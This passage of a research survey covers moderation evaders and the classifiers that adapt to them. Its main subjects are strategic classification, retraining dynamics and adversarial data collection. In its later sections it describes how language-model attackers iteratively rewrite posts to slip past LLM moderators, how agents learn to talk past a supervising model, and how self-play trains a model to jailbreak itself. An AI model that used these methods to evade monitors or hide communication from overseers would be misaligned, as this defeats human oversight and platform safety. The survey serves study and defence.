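Assuming a single scale is also "a strong and somewhat unrealistic requirement", according to *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020). An evader can change the spelling, the wording or the account, and the difficulty of one change is a poor guide to the difficulty of another. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for general cost functions, even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

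They tested their method on 7,076 user tips from Apontador, a Brazilian site for reviewing places. Half of the tips were spam. The method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong. But the gaming was simulated, and they call their own cost figures "rather arbitrary".

### When retraining settles

Platforms usually retrain the moderator on recent posts, then retrain it again after evaders react, rather than solving for an equilibrium. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this repeated retraining converges. They write *D*(*θ*) for whatever data appear once the rule *θ* is in use, whereas strategic classification derives people's reactions from their payoffs and costs.

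A rule is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same rule back:

*θ*<sub>stable</sub> = argmin<sub>*θ*</sub> E<sub>*Z*∼*D*(*θ*<sub>stable</sub>)</sub> *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*).

Here *ℓ* is the loss, a measure of error, E is its average and argmin means "the *θ* that makes this smallest". A rule is optimal if no other rule would have a lower loss on the data *that* rule would produce:

*θ*<sub>optimal</sub> = argmin<sub>*θ*</sub> E<sub>*Z*∼*D*(*θ*)</sub> *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*).

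Finding the optimal rule requires anticipating how the rule will change the data, as the leader in a Stackelberg game anticipates the follower's response. Retraining fits the rule to the latest data without anticipating that change, so it can find only a stable rule.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and changing a sign adapts their example to moderation. Suppose half the posts in a queue contain a certain emoji. When the moderator ignores the emoji, 80% of the posts with it are drug advertisements, as are 20% of the posts without it. The moderator predicts that a post is an advertisement with probability 1/2 + *θ* if it has the emoji and 1/2 − *θ* if it doesn't. As the moderator gives the emoji more weight *θ*, more sellers stop using it, so the true rates become 1/2 + (0.3 − 0.5*θ*) for posts with the emoji and 1/2 − (0.3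 − 0.5*θ*) for posts without it.

At the stable weight of 0.2, the moderator correctly predicts that 70% of emoji posts are advertisements. At the optimal weight of 0.15, it predicts 65% although the true rate is 72.5%, but its average squared error is slightly lower, 0.205 instead of 0.21. Because the moderator relies less on the emoji, more sellers keep using it, and the emoji remains a better clue. Retraining would remove this advantage: because the 65% prediction is too low, it would raise the weight to 0.225, then lower it to 0.1875, and so on towards 0.2.

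Whether retraining converges depends on how strongly people react. Let *ε* be the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the rule. Let *γ* measure how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and *β* how quickly its slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so the process converges if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

In the emoji example, the distance halves every round. The stable rule is also close to the optimal one when *ε* is small, so retraining does little harm if evaders react weakly.

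If sellers react strongly, retraining may never settle. Suppose all the sellers abandon the emoji as soon as the moderator puts the probability of an advertisement at 1/2 or more, and all return when it falls below 1/2. When the sellers are there, only their posts matter, and when they leave, only harmless posts remain. Retraining then gives an estimate of 1, then 0, then 1 again, and each estimate is completely wrong once the sellers respond. No stable rule exists. The best rule keeps the estimate at 1/2, which gives a squared error of 0.25 instead of 1. Anyone checking recent posts would think this rule was useless, because no seller uses the emoji while it is in force. A developer who deletes an old spam rule because nothing matches it any more could be making this mistake.

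The theorem assumes that the loss curves in a well-behaved way, which is a poor fit for large neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the approach to them by letting the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its internal parameters. A harder problem is that a platform doesn't know its *ε*. Perdomo and colleagues could choose the value of *ε* because they tested the theory on simulated loan applicants.

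### Why the average settles and the play does not

So far both sides have jumped to a new best response at each turn. They could instead adjust gradually, shifting towards whatever has worked best. Mathematicians have known for decades that if both players in a zero-sum game learn by some gradual rules of this kind, their average play converges to equilibrium. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that, for a large family of these rules, the players' strategies at each moment do not converge. If the equilibrium uses every option, the players keep returning almost exactly to where they started.

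The two-disguise game shows how both things can be true. Take one rule from the family, in which the logarithm of the odds of choosing an option, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) for disguise A, rises at a rate equal to that option's current advantage. For the evader, the advantage of A over B is

(0.8 − 0.7*p*) − (0.2 + 0.7*p*) = 0.6 − 1.4*p*.

The evader therefore drifts towards A while the moderator watches for it less than 3/7 of the time, and away from A otherwise. The moderator drifts towards watching for A while the evader uses it more than half the time. If the evader is using A heavily, the moderator watches for A more and more, and once *p* passes 3/7 the evader starts to move to B. But *p* keeps rising until *q* falls below 1/2, and by then *p* is far above 3/7. Each side keeps overshooting, and together they circle the equilibrium.

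Over one full circuit, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) ends where it began, so its rate of change must average zero. That rate is 0.6 − 1.4*p*, so *p* must average 3/7, even though the moderator is only passing through 3/7 on its way to somewhere else. The players also can't spiral inwards, because the product

*q*<sup>1/2</sup>(1 − *q*)<sup>1/2</sup>*p*<sup>3/7</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>4/7</sup>

stays constant as they move. It is largest at the equilibrium, so players who start anywhere else never arrive.

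This matters to a platform because it runs its latest moderator, not the average of all its past ones. Survival might average 0.5 over a year and still be far higher in a given week. To get the protection of the average, the platform would have to keep old versions of the moderator and choose among them at random.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues assume that both sides adjust continuously, whereas platforms retrain in steps. They also cover games in which some options are not used in any equilibrium. Players gradually abandon those options and then cycle among the rest. Play settles completely only if the game has a single equilibrium and each side uses just one option in it.

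### Improvement and cycles in the same game

Cycling is not the whole story, since some filters really are better than others. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, separated the two. Let *φ*(*v*, *w*) be the margin by which player *v* beats player *w*. In a transitive game every player has a rating *f*, and

*φ*(*v*, *w*) = *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*),

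so a player who improves does better against everyone. In a cyclic game, such as rock-paper-scissors, each player's margins average zero over all opponents, so every gain against one is a loss against another. The researchers proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one.

A game is symmetric if both players choose from the same strategies. Evaders and moderators have different strategies, but we can make their contest symmetric by forming teams, each with one evader and one moderator. When team A plays team B, A's margin is the survival of A's evader against B's moderator, minus the survival of B's evader against A's moderator. The two-disguise game allows four teams, and they form a ring where each beats the next.

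| Winning team | Losing team | Margin | Margin without B's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses B, watches for A | Uses A, watches for A | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Uses A, watches for A | Uses A, watches for B | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Uses A, watches for B | Uses B, watches for B | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Uses B, watches for B | Uses B, watches for A | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.7 |

A team's rating is its average margin over all four teams, which is 0.05 for the teams that use B and −0.05 for the teams that use A. Using B instead of A therefore adds 0.1 to a team's margin against any opponent, and this is the transitive part of the game. Subtracting it, as in the last column, leaves a perfect cycle with a margin of 0.7 at every step. A learner in this game can make a little real progress, but it will mostly go in circles, clearly beating its previous opponent at each step.

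*A-PSRO* (2023) describes most real-world games as mixtures of this kind, in which learning often stalls in the cyclic part. The proportions matter for moderation. A model that can read every altered spelling does better against everyone who uses them, but replacing last month's slang with this month's in a blocklist only continues the cycle.

A player can't easily tell the parts apart. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a strategy that always seems to lose may belong to a cycle that nobody has seen in full. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would think rock was worthless until scissors appeared.

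### Assumptions that fail in moderation

Moderation is not a zero-sum game. When a platform wrongly removes a sex educator's post, the platform and the educator both lose, and no scammer gains. In Dalvi and colleagues' spam experiment, the spammer gained 20 points and the filter lost 1 when a spam message got through. When the filter blocked a legitimate message, it lost between 10 and 1,000 points and the spammer gained nothing.

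Changing this assumption in the two-disguise game changes how the evader plays but not how the moderator does. Suppose disguise A uses ordinary words, so that watching for it produces false positives that do the platform as much harm as 0.14 of a surviving message per post. At equilibrium the moderator still watches for A 3/7 of the time, because that rate makes the evader indifferent between A and B. The evader now uses A 60% of the time, because at its previous rate the moderator would do better to watch only for B. Messages still survive half the time, but the platform's total loss rises from 0.5 to 0.56. *Consensus Multiplicative Weights Update* (2021) extends the split into transitive and cyclic parts to games like this one by adding parts in which the players' interests coincide.

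The models also tend to treat evaders as one opponent. A group of evaders can produce the equilibrium without anyone choosing at random, if half always use A and half always use B. But the split may not be even, and people may be slow to change. If 70% of evaders stick with A, as some spammers stuck with old tactics, the moderator should watch for A all the time, and survival falls to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) doesn't assume the platform knows how hard it is for each person to evade. Instead, the platform learns from how people respond to one rule after another.

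The theory fails most seriously when the set of moves grows. Perdomo and colleagues require a rule to produce the same data whenever a platform uses it. A platform that went back to last year's rule would not get last year's posts, because evaders have since learned new disguises and their readers have learned to understand them. The result that rules converge to a stable one therefore applies only to the periods between inventions. Dalvi and colleagues left for future work the case where the classifier gains new features in each round. Once somebody has described a new disguise, researchers can use the theory to calculate its value, as with disguise C, but they have to find out how often new disguises appear by watching evaders or building programs that search for new moves.

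## Testing moderation systems against adapting evaders

Moderators can find new disguises before evaders do by paying people to look for them. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) describes an early version of this method, in which people tried to write offensive messages that a classifier would accept, and the researchers retrained the classifier on the ones that succeeded. These messages contained less profanity than those in existing datasets and relied more on figurative language, negation and knowledge of the world.

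### Four rounds against a hate-speech classifier

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, ran four rounds of this kind. They started with a classifier trained on 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets. Twenty trained annotators then wrote hateful and harmless statements, trying to get the classifier to mislabel them, and saw how it labelled each one. After each round, the researchers retrained the classifier on the old and new entries together, and the annotators moved on to the retrained version. The finished dataset has 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful.

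| Round | The annotators' task | Entries | Entries that fooled the classifier | Hateful entries missed | Harmless entries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write anything that might fool it | 11,157 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | Work from a list of known weaknesses | 9,996 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | Adapt real hateful content | 9,950 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | Adapt content about one assigned group | 10,152 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

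(The paper's text swaps the figures for hateful and harmless entries, but only the arrangement shown here reproduces the overall rates.)

The overall error rate halved, mostly after the first retraining. From the second round to the fourth, all the improvement came from fewer false positives, while the classifier missed a slightly larger share of hateful entries. One reason is that the annotators wrote more veiled hostility, which grew from 15% of hateful entries in the second round to 29% in the fourth. Across those rounds, veiled hostility fooled the classifier 46% of the time, compared with only 18% for threats.

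The drop in the classifier's error rate between the first two rounds is hard to interpret because the task changed. From the second round on, half the entries were copies of other entries, edited just enough to turn hateful text harmless or the reverse. Annotators wrote these without seeing the classifier's response, which probably made the copies less likely to fool it. But the annotators were also getting better at the job, so the drop may understate how much the classifier improved.

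A fixed test avoids both problems. On held-out entries from the fourth round, the original classifier scored 61 out of 100 on macro F1, a measure that gives hateful and harmless entries equal weight, and the final one scored 76. A classifier trained on the fourth round alone scored 70, but it also had far less training data. A later German study, *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024), kept the amount constant at 800 examples and found that a mixture from all four of its rounds worked much better than examples from any single round. The spam researchers who recommended combining old and new filters had reached a similar conclusion.

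Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested whether annotators fool a classifier less often over time because they run out of ideas. They used a different task, judging whether a statement follows from a paragraph, and ran it for 20 rounds. One group of workers faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round, and another faced the original model throughout. The first group succeeded less and less, while the second kept fooling its model at a fairly constant rate, which shows that the decline came from retraining and not from workers running out of ideas.

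For the first four rounds, training on ordinary examples produced the most accurate model. By the end, the model trained against adapting writers made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples, on a test that experts had written without trying to fool any model. But all the statements were about the same ten paragraphs, which limited what the writers could say.

### A new tactic

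*Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) added three rounds to the earlier four on hate speech. Ten annotators tried to fool the classifier, using at least one emoji in every entry. The error rate rose by 35 percentage points to over 60%, higher than in the first of the original four rounds. Retraining on about 2,000 entries with emoji cut the error rate by 24 points, and the next retraining cut it by one more point.

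The attackers' success fell once the moderator had learned to recognize the new tactic, but it stayed above its old level, as with disguise C in the last section's invented game. The error rate settled at roughly 38%, compared with 28% before the attackers started using emoji.

The retraining barely affected performance on text without emoji, where the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.85 to 0.84. On a separate set of test sentences, the classifier caught 83% of hateful statements in which an emoji replaced the name of the targeted group, up from 33%. However, after each of the first two retrainings, it still wrongly flagged more than half of a set of neutral sentences saying only that someone's new manager belonged to a particular group.

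Kirk and colleagues chose the new tactic themselves and told the annotators to use it. Their results show how quickly a classifier can recover from a new tactic once it is given labelled examples, but not how often people would come up with new tactics.

### Machine-written attacks

Human attackers are expensive. Vidgen and colleagues paid their annotators £16 an hour over four months and had to look after their welfare because the work involved reading and writing hate speech. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) instead used the language model GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them meant to be toxic and half harmless. Almost none contained slurs or swearwords.

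GPT-3 generated 14,174 of the statements with a search procedure designed to mislead the classifier HateBERT. At each step, the search weighed how natural the next word would be against how far it would push HateBERT towards the wrong label. In a comparison of 250 statements, HateBERT misclassified 26.4% of those written with the search and 16.8% of those written without it.

The search often made the statements less toxic as well. When the researchers prompted GPT-3 for toxic statements, human raters judged 67.7% of its ordinary output toxic, but 40.3% of the output generated to fool the classifier. A test that relied only on the classifier's labels would therefore overstate the attacker's success.

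Retraining on the statements helped. Hartvigsen and colleagues measured this by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic statement above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. HateBERT's AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.71 and from 0.60 to 0.67 on two collections of human-written text, and from 0.47 to 0.66 on a third, which came from *Learning from the Worst*.

The AUC rose much further on GPT-3's own statements, from 0.57 to 0.96. HateBERT had evidently learned some features of GPT-3's writing that do not carry over to human writing, even though most raters thought people had written 90.5% of the statements. A moderator that trains only against artificial evaders may therefore perform much better in testing than on a platform.

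### Twelve rounds against language-model moderators

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well large language models moderate posts when an evader can keep trying. The researchers, who work at Alibaba, collected 5,002 posts that had escaped moderation on Chinese platforms until users reported them. The posts were already disguised with homophones, split characters or coded expressions, and they fall into five categories of equal size: pornography, gambling and fraud, abuse, spam, and advertising that directs users to outside contacts.

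Software grouped the posts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts with similar meanings and disguises. The attacker must find one tactic that works across a cluster. This resembles how a disguise spreads among real evaders more closely than rewriting each post separately would.

Each round has three steps. A language model rewrites the cluster's posts using the current tactic. The moderator under test then blocks or passes each rewrite and gives a reason, while a judge, also a language model, compares the rewrite with the original and rates how much of the harmful meaning a person could still recover. Finally, a model reads all the results and proposes a new tactic. The score for a tactic on a cluster of *n* posts is

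score = (1/*n*) Σ *b*·*c*,

where *b* is 1 if the moderator passes the rewrite and 0 if it blocks it, and *c* is the judge's rating on a scale from 0 to 1. A new tactic replaces the old one only if it scores higher on the same posts. After twelve rounds, the researchers calculate the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past the moderator with their harmful meaning intact. They count a rewrite as a success if *b* = 1 and *c* is at least 0.5.

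| Moderator | Posts missed without rewriting | Attack success after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| **Average** | **38.4%** | **80.3%** |

Most of the increase came in the early rounds. Among these seven models, attacks succeeded most often with pornography (91.7%) and gambling and fraud (89.8%), and least often with abuse (62.5%).

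Small open models did worse, with an average attack success rate of 91.2%. Jian and colleagues trained three of them on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform, half of which were harmful. This lowered the rate for one model from 92.2% to 89.1%, but the rates for the other two rose slightly. The training posts were ordinary moderation data, without the rewrites that had evaded the models. Training on those rewrites would probably have helped more, as it did in the emoji experiment, at least until the attacker found another tactic.

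The attacker has advantages that few real evaders have. It can read the moderator's reason for every decision, and it can keep trying without having its account closed. A cluster contains 22 posts on average, so twelve rounds allow more than 260 attempts.

The choice of attacker matters as much as the choice of moderator. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the main experiment used to write, judge and revise, succeeded 73% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen3-32B succeeded 39.9% of the time, barely more than the 37.1% of posts that Gemini missed without rewriting. GPT-5.5 succeeded 12.3% of the time, mainly because it refused to help or wrote something harmless. An evader would choose the model that cooperates, so the highest figure is the most relevant to a platform.

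The tactics also worked on moderators they weren't developed against. Rewrites optimized against one of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 49% to 55% of the time against the other two, without further changes. A platform that switched to a competing model would stop some of these attacks, but many would still work.

### Can the judge recognize a successful attack?

The attack success rates depend on the judge correctly identifying which rewrites keep their meaning. Jian and colleagues had people check 438 rewrites that got past a moderator. The people agreed that 228 of the 272 rewrites the judge counted as successes were still harmful, a precision of 83.8%.

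People also judged 128 of the 166 rewrites that the judge rejected to be harmful, or 77%. They considered 81.3% of the whole sample harmful, so the judge's approval is weak evidence that a rewrite kept its meaning. The judge missed 36% of the rewrites that people considered harmful.

Jian and colleagues conclude that their attack success rate is a conservative lower bound. This doesn't follow from the precision alone, because the judge makes errors in both directions. If 83.8% of the counted successes are real, the average of 80.3% falls to about 67%. That figure leaves out harmful rewrites that got past the moderator but were rejected by the judge. If every remaining rewrite had got past the moderator, and 77% of those were harmful, the total would be about 82%. The true rate probably lies between these two figures, and even 67% is far above the 38.4% of posts that the moderators missed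 without rewriting.

There are two further reasons for caution. The researchers say they drew 260 rewrites from each side of the judge's threshold, but they report 272 above it, so one of the numbers must be wrong. The judge also sees the original post beside the rewrite, while a real reader sees only the rewrite. Seeing the original makes a rewrite easier to follow, so the judge may count some rewrites as readable that an ordinary customer would not understand.

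The benchmark also contains no permitted posts, so the scores can't show which model a platform should use. The researchers instructed the moderators to pass a post when the evidence was insufficient. A stricter instruction would probably have stopped more of the rewrites, but *EvoHarmBench* can't measure how many more false positives it would have caused.

The moderator learns nothing during the twelve rounds, so the experiment measures only what an evader can achieve before the platform responds. The table also omits stronger models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released since. Using these as moderators might lower the attack success rate, but an evader could use an equally strong model to write the attacks.

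### Agents that talk past a supervisor

One writer is enough to attack a moderator, but testing whether evaders can communicate also requires a reader who understands the message. *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore used language-model agents that passed information to each other while another model supervised them. The supervisor checked each exchange with a keyword filter and then with GPT-3.5. If it found a violation, it usually ended the conversation and reported to the agents which text had broken the rule and why. The agents used this record to revise their instructions to themselves before the next round.

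In one scenario, two agents had to tell each other a number between 1 and 100 without talking about numbers. In another, a buyer and a seller arranged an illegal pet sale. GPT-4 agents learned faster than GPT-3.5 agents in both. In the number game, they needed 7 rounds to reach the conversation length that GPT-3.5 agents reached in 17. In the pet trade, they could reliably avoid detection after about 10 rounds, while GPT-3.5 agents needed 25.

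The third scenario was a forum discussion about releasing treated nuclear wastewater into the sea, in which the supervisor deleted offending replies but let the discussion continue. Four agents had to get ten replies past it. In the first round this took 27 attempts with GPT-4 and 102 with GPT-3.5. After ten rounds of adaptation, it took an average of 11.7 attempts with GPT-4 and 26.7 with GPT-3.5. However, the agents often failed to make their positions clear. One published GPT-4 reply describes a skilled navigator in unfamiliar waters, and a reader would struggle to tell which side the agent was on.

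The agents' guesses in the number game also became more accurate, but this is weak evidence that they had developed a code. The numbers in the experiment were 58 and 32, so an agent that understood nothing and always guessed 50 would have been off by only 8 and 18. Cai and colleagues noticed that the agents guessed 58 more accurately, and suggested that a number near the middle is easier to describe.

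Cai, Zhang and colleagues fixed this problem in *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (2025) by choosing new information at random for each round. They used a four-digit password game and another pet trade, and ran 15 trials of 50 rounds for each condition, with up to five turns of conversation per round. GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-3.5 as the supervisor.

They also added a genetic algorithm, a method that improves a population of candidate solutions by selecting, combining and altering them. Here the candidates are short written tactics, some for avoiding detection and others for being understood. The program gives tactic *i* the score

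*S*<sub>*i*</sub>/*T*<sub>*i*</sub> + *c*√(ln *T*/*T*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *S*<sub>*i*</sub> is how often the tactic has worked, *T*<sub>*i*</sub> is how often the agents have tried it, *T* is the number of uses of all tactics, and *c* sets how much the program favours tactics it knows little about. Suppose *c* is 1 and the agents have used tactics 100 times in all. A tactic that worked in 6 of 10 attempts scores 1.28, while one that worked in 1 of 2 scores 2.02, so the agents are more likely to try the second again. The program sometimes merges two tactics, or writes new ones based on recent violations, and it discards the weakest when there are more than 20.

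The conversations grew longer over the rounds, though not steadily. In the password game, most models peaked around round 20, declined for a while and then recovered. GPT-4o did best overall, averaging 84 of a possible 250 turns per trial in the password game and 136 in the pet trade. Even in the pet trade, it averaged fewer than three of the five possible turns per round. The version without the genetic algorithm was sometimes slightly ahead early on, but the full version did better over the whole trial, especially after round 35. The researchers did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

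Accuracy also rose, but the way Cai and colleagues calculated it makes the rise difficult to interpret. A conversation that the supervisor stopped counted as zero, so

average accuracy = share of conversations completed × accuracy in completed conversations.

Suppose agents get half the information right in every conversation they finish and score zero in the rest. If the share they finish rises from 20% to 60%, their average accuracy triples from 10% to 30%, although they understand each other no better. Reporting the completion rate separately from accuracy in finished conversations would show whether the agents had learned to communicate or only to avoid interruption.

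In both studies, the supervisor kept the same rule and model throughout, and the most successful evaders ran on a stronger model than the supervisor. When GPT-4o-mini ran both the evaders and the supervisor in the pet trade, the evaders managed 74 turns, compared with 136 when they used the stronger model. A platform that upgraded its moderator might see much less evasion than the best results suggest.

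### What simulated users can show about real ones

In the 2025 study, forty people each read ten successful GPT-4o conversations and rated them from 1 to 5 on how clear, realistic and evasive they were. Most average ratings were 3.4 or higher. But the readers knew that the speakers were trying to get past a moderator, so they could look for hidden meanings. They also saw no conversations by human evaders, so there is no baseline for judging whether 3.4 is high.

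The ratings may not measure realism well, because readers tended to find the password game more realistic than the pet trade, though few people on social media hint at digits by describing phases of the moon. In the pet trade, one agent called a parrot a "tropical chatterbird", and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that such phrases can sound forced. They also report that the agents relied on analogies and hints and rarely invented specialized code words, as real evaders do. Words such as "unalive" became useful because thousands of people learned them, a process that two agents in a private conversation can't reproduce.

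Other researchers have found similar weaknesses in simulations of social media. A review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), found that the field had not sufficiently checked its simulations against reality, and argued that language models may make such checks harder because their behavior is hard to explain. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) cites large replication efforts in which simulated participants exaggerated or contradicted the effects found in people.

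*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) notes that language-model agents can also vary less than people do. This matters especially for evasion, because one unusually inventive person can create a disguise that others then copy. A simulation that models the average user accurately could still miss the person who invents a disguise like "rice bunny".

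The instructions also determine much of what simulated users do. Cai and colleagues told their agents to evade the supervisor, and the agents tried to. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2025) built a simulator that runs the same conversation with and without moderation. They found that personalized interventions worked best at influencing toxic behaviour. When a moderator intervenes on a real platform, some people comply, some disguise their words and some leave. We can't learn from either simulation how many will do each, since one is about evasion and the other about toxicity.

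Simulated evaders are more useful for testing moderators than for predicting people. If an agent gets a readable message past a moderator, the moderator has a weakness, whether or not any human would have written that message. *EvoHarmBench* supports this kind of conclusion, and has the advantage of starting from real posts. If an agent fails, we learn little, because people may still succeed. We also can't convert the number of rounds an agent needs into days or weeks on a platform.

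Researchers would have to compare simulated users with real ones to make claims about people. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, argue for making this comparison in the setting the simulation was built for. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) uses a simple check, training a classifier to distinguish model-written replies from human ones and testing whether it beats the 50% expected from guessing.

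For evasion, a stricter check would be to give agents a platform's past rules and filters and see whether the agents arrive at the disguises its users later adopted. Instagram's 2012 hashtag restrictions would be a good test case because researchers have recorded the variants that followed. But a current language model's training data probably includes descriptions of those variants, so the model could reproduce them without predicting them. Researchers would need a model whose training data ended before the restrictions began, or a new set of restrictions whose results nobody has seen yet.

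## How self-play trains an attacker and a defender together

In the experiments described so far, researchers trained at most one of the two sides. Self-play trains both, and its fullest tests involve chatbots rather than platforms. The attacker writes jailbreaks, which are requests meant to draw out a harmful answer. The defender is the chatbot, which should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

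Liu, Jiang and colleagues describe a system called Self-RedTeam in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2026, first posted in June 2025). The system uses one language model as both attacker and defender, so the model learns to resist attacks that it invents itself.

### One training round

Each round starts with a seed, a plain request from a public dataset called WildJailbreak. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files, and half are benign, such as a request for a program that reads public files. The model first receives instructions to act as the attacker, then reasons privately and rewrites the seed. Its goal is to make a harmful seed harder to recognize while keeping its purpose, or to make a benign seed look suspicious while keeping it harmless.

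The same model then acts as the defender and receives the rewritten request, but it cannot see the attacker's reasoning. It also reasons privately before answering. The attacker rewrites only half of the seeds, and the defender gets the rest unchanged so that it also practises on plain requests.

A separate model, WildGuard, acts as the judge. It decides whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. These three verdicts determine the defender's main reward,

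*R*<sub>D</sub> = *R*<sub>harm</sub> + *R*<sub>refusal</sub>.

The harm reward is positive for a harmless answer and negative for a harmful one. The refusal reward is positive if the defender refuses a harmful request or answers a benign one, and negative otherwise. The attacker receives −*R*<sub>D</sub>, which makes this part of the game zero-sum. If each reward is worth one point, the totals are as follows.

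| Request | Defender's answer | Harm reward | Refusal reward | Defender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Answers harmlessly without refusing | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Benign | Answers harmlessly | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Benign | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Benign | Gives a harmful answer | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Training includes benign seeds because a defender that saw only harmful requests could get the top score by refusing everything. With these seeds, the attacker can also do well by making a harmless request look so bad that the defender refuses it, which is the chatbot's version of a false positive.

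The attacker also earns a reward for keeping the seed's intent. It gains points if the judge puts the rewritten request in the same category as the seed, harmful or benign, and loses points otherwise. Without this reward, the attacker could turn benign seeds into harmful requests, and the defender would no longer see a balanced mixture. The check is loose. A request for help with fraud can become one for help with burglary and still pass, because both are harmful.

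Finally, the program updates the model by reinforcement learning, which makes an output more likely if it scored better than usual and less likely if it scored worse. Because one model learns from two opposing rewards, the program compares attacks only with attacks and answers only with answers, a separation that Liu and colleagues found critical. A further penalty keeps the model from drifting far from its original behaviour. Training ran for 200 steps, each on a batch of seeds, and took two to four hours on four high-end graphics processors.

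### What the theorem guarantees

Let *A* be the attacker's strategy, *D* the defender's, and *r*(*x*, *y*) the judge's score for the answer *y* to the request *x*. An unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1, depending on how good it is. The two players then pursue

min<sub>*A*</sub> max<sub>*D*</sub> E[*r*(*x*, *y*)],

where E is the average over the requests the attacker sends and the answers the defender gives. Liu and colleagues prove that if the players reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to *every* request scores at least 0, so the judge considers it safe.

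The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender would give an unsafe answer to some request at equilibrium. The attacker could then send only that request and give the defender a score of −1. An attacker at equilibrium is already doing as well as it can, so the defender's score must be −1. But a defender that refused everything would score at least 0. The defender could therefore gain by changing only its own strategy, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

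The last step depends on a refusal scoring zero, meaning that the judge treats it as safe but unhelpful. If refusals could score below zero, refusing everything might not be an improvement. The rewards in the table also nearly break the argument. With equal weights, a harmful answer to a benign request scores 0, the same as a refusal, so the score no longer separates safe answers from unsafe ones. The proof works if the harm reward is larger than the refusal reward, because every harmful answer then scores below zero and every refusal above it.

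Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one. The theorem also covers only the zero-sum part of the game. They treat the other rewards, for keeping the seed's intent and for formatting the private reasoning correctly, as limits on which strategies the players may use.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that the guarantee has another gap, because it holds only on average. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same request differently each time. A defender might answer one unusual request well nine times out of ten, scoring 1, and harmfully the tenth time, scoring −1, for an average of 0.8. If some other request holds the defender to an average of 0.5, the attacker has no reason to send the unusual one. The defender then never sees the unusual request and gains nothing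 by fixing the flaw, so the flaw can survive at equilibrium.

Wen and colleagues therefore aim for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender responds as well as possible to every request, including those the attacker would never send. If each request has a safe fallback, every answer this defender might give is safe. But the defender trains only on requests the attacker sends, so this equilibrium is harder to approach in practice.

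### Results on five models

Liu and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and two versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the second of which had already had its safety training removed. The table shows percentages before and after self-play. The first two columns give attack success rates on disguised harmful requests, so lower is better.

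| Model | WildGuardTest attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Suspicious-looking benign requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.5 → 24.5 | 86.6 → 53.9 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.3 → 17.9 | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
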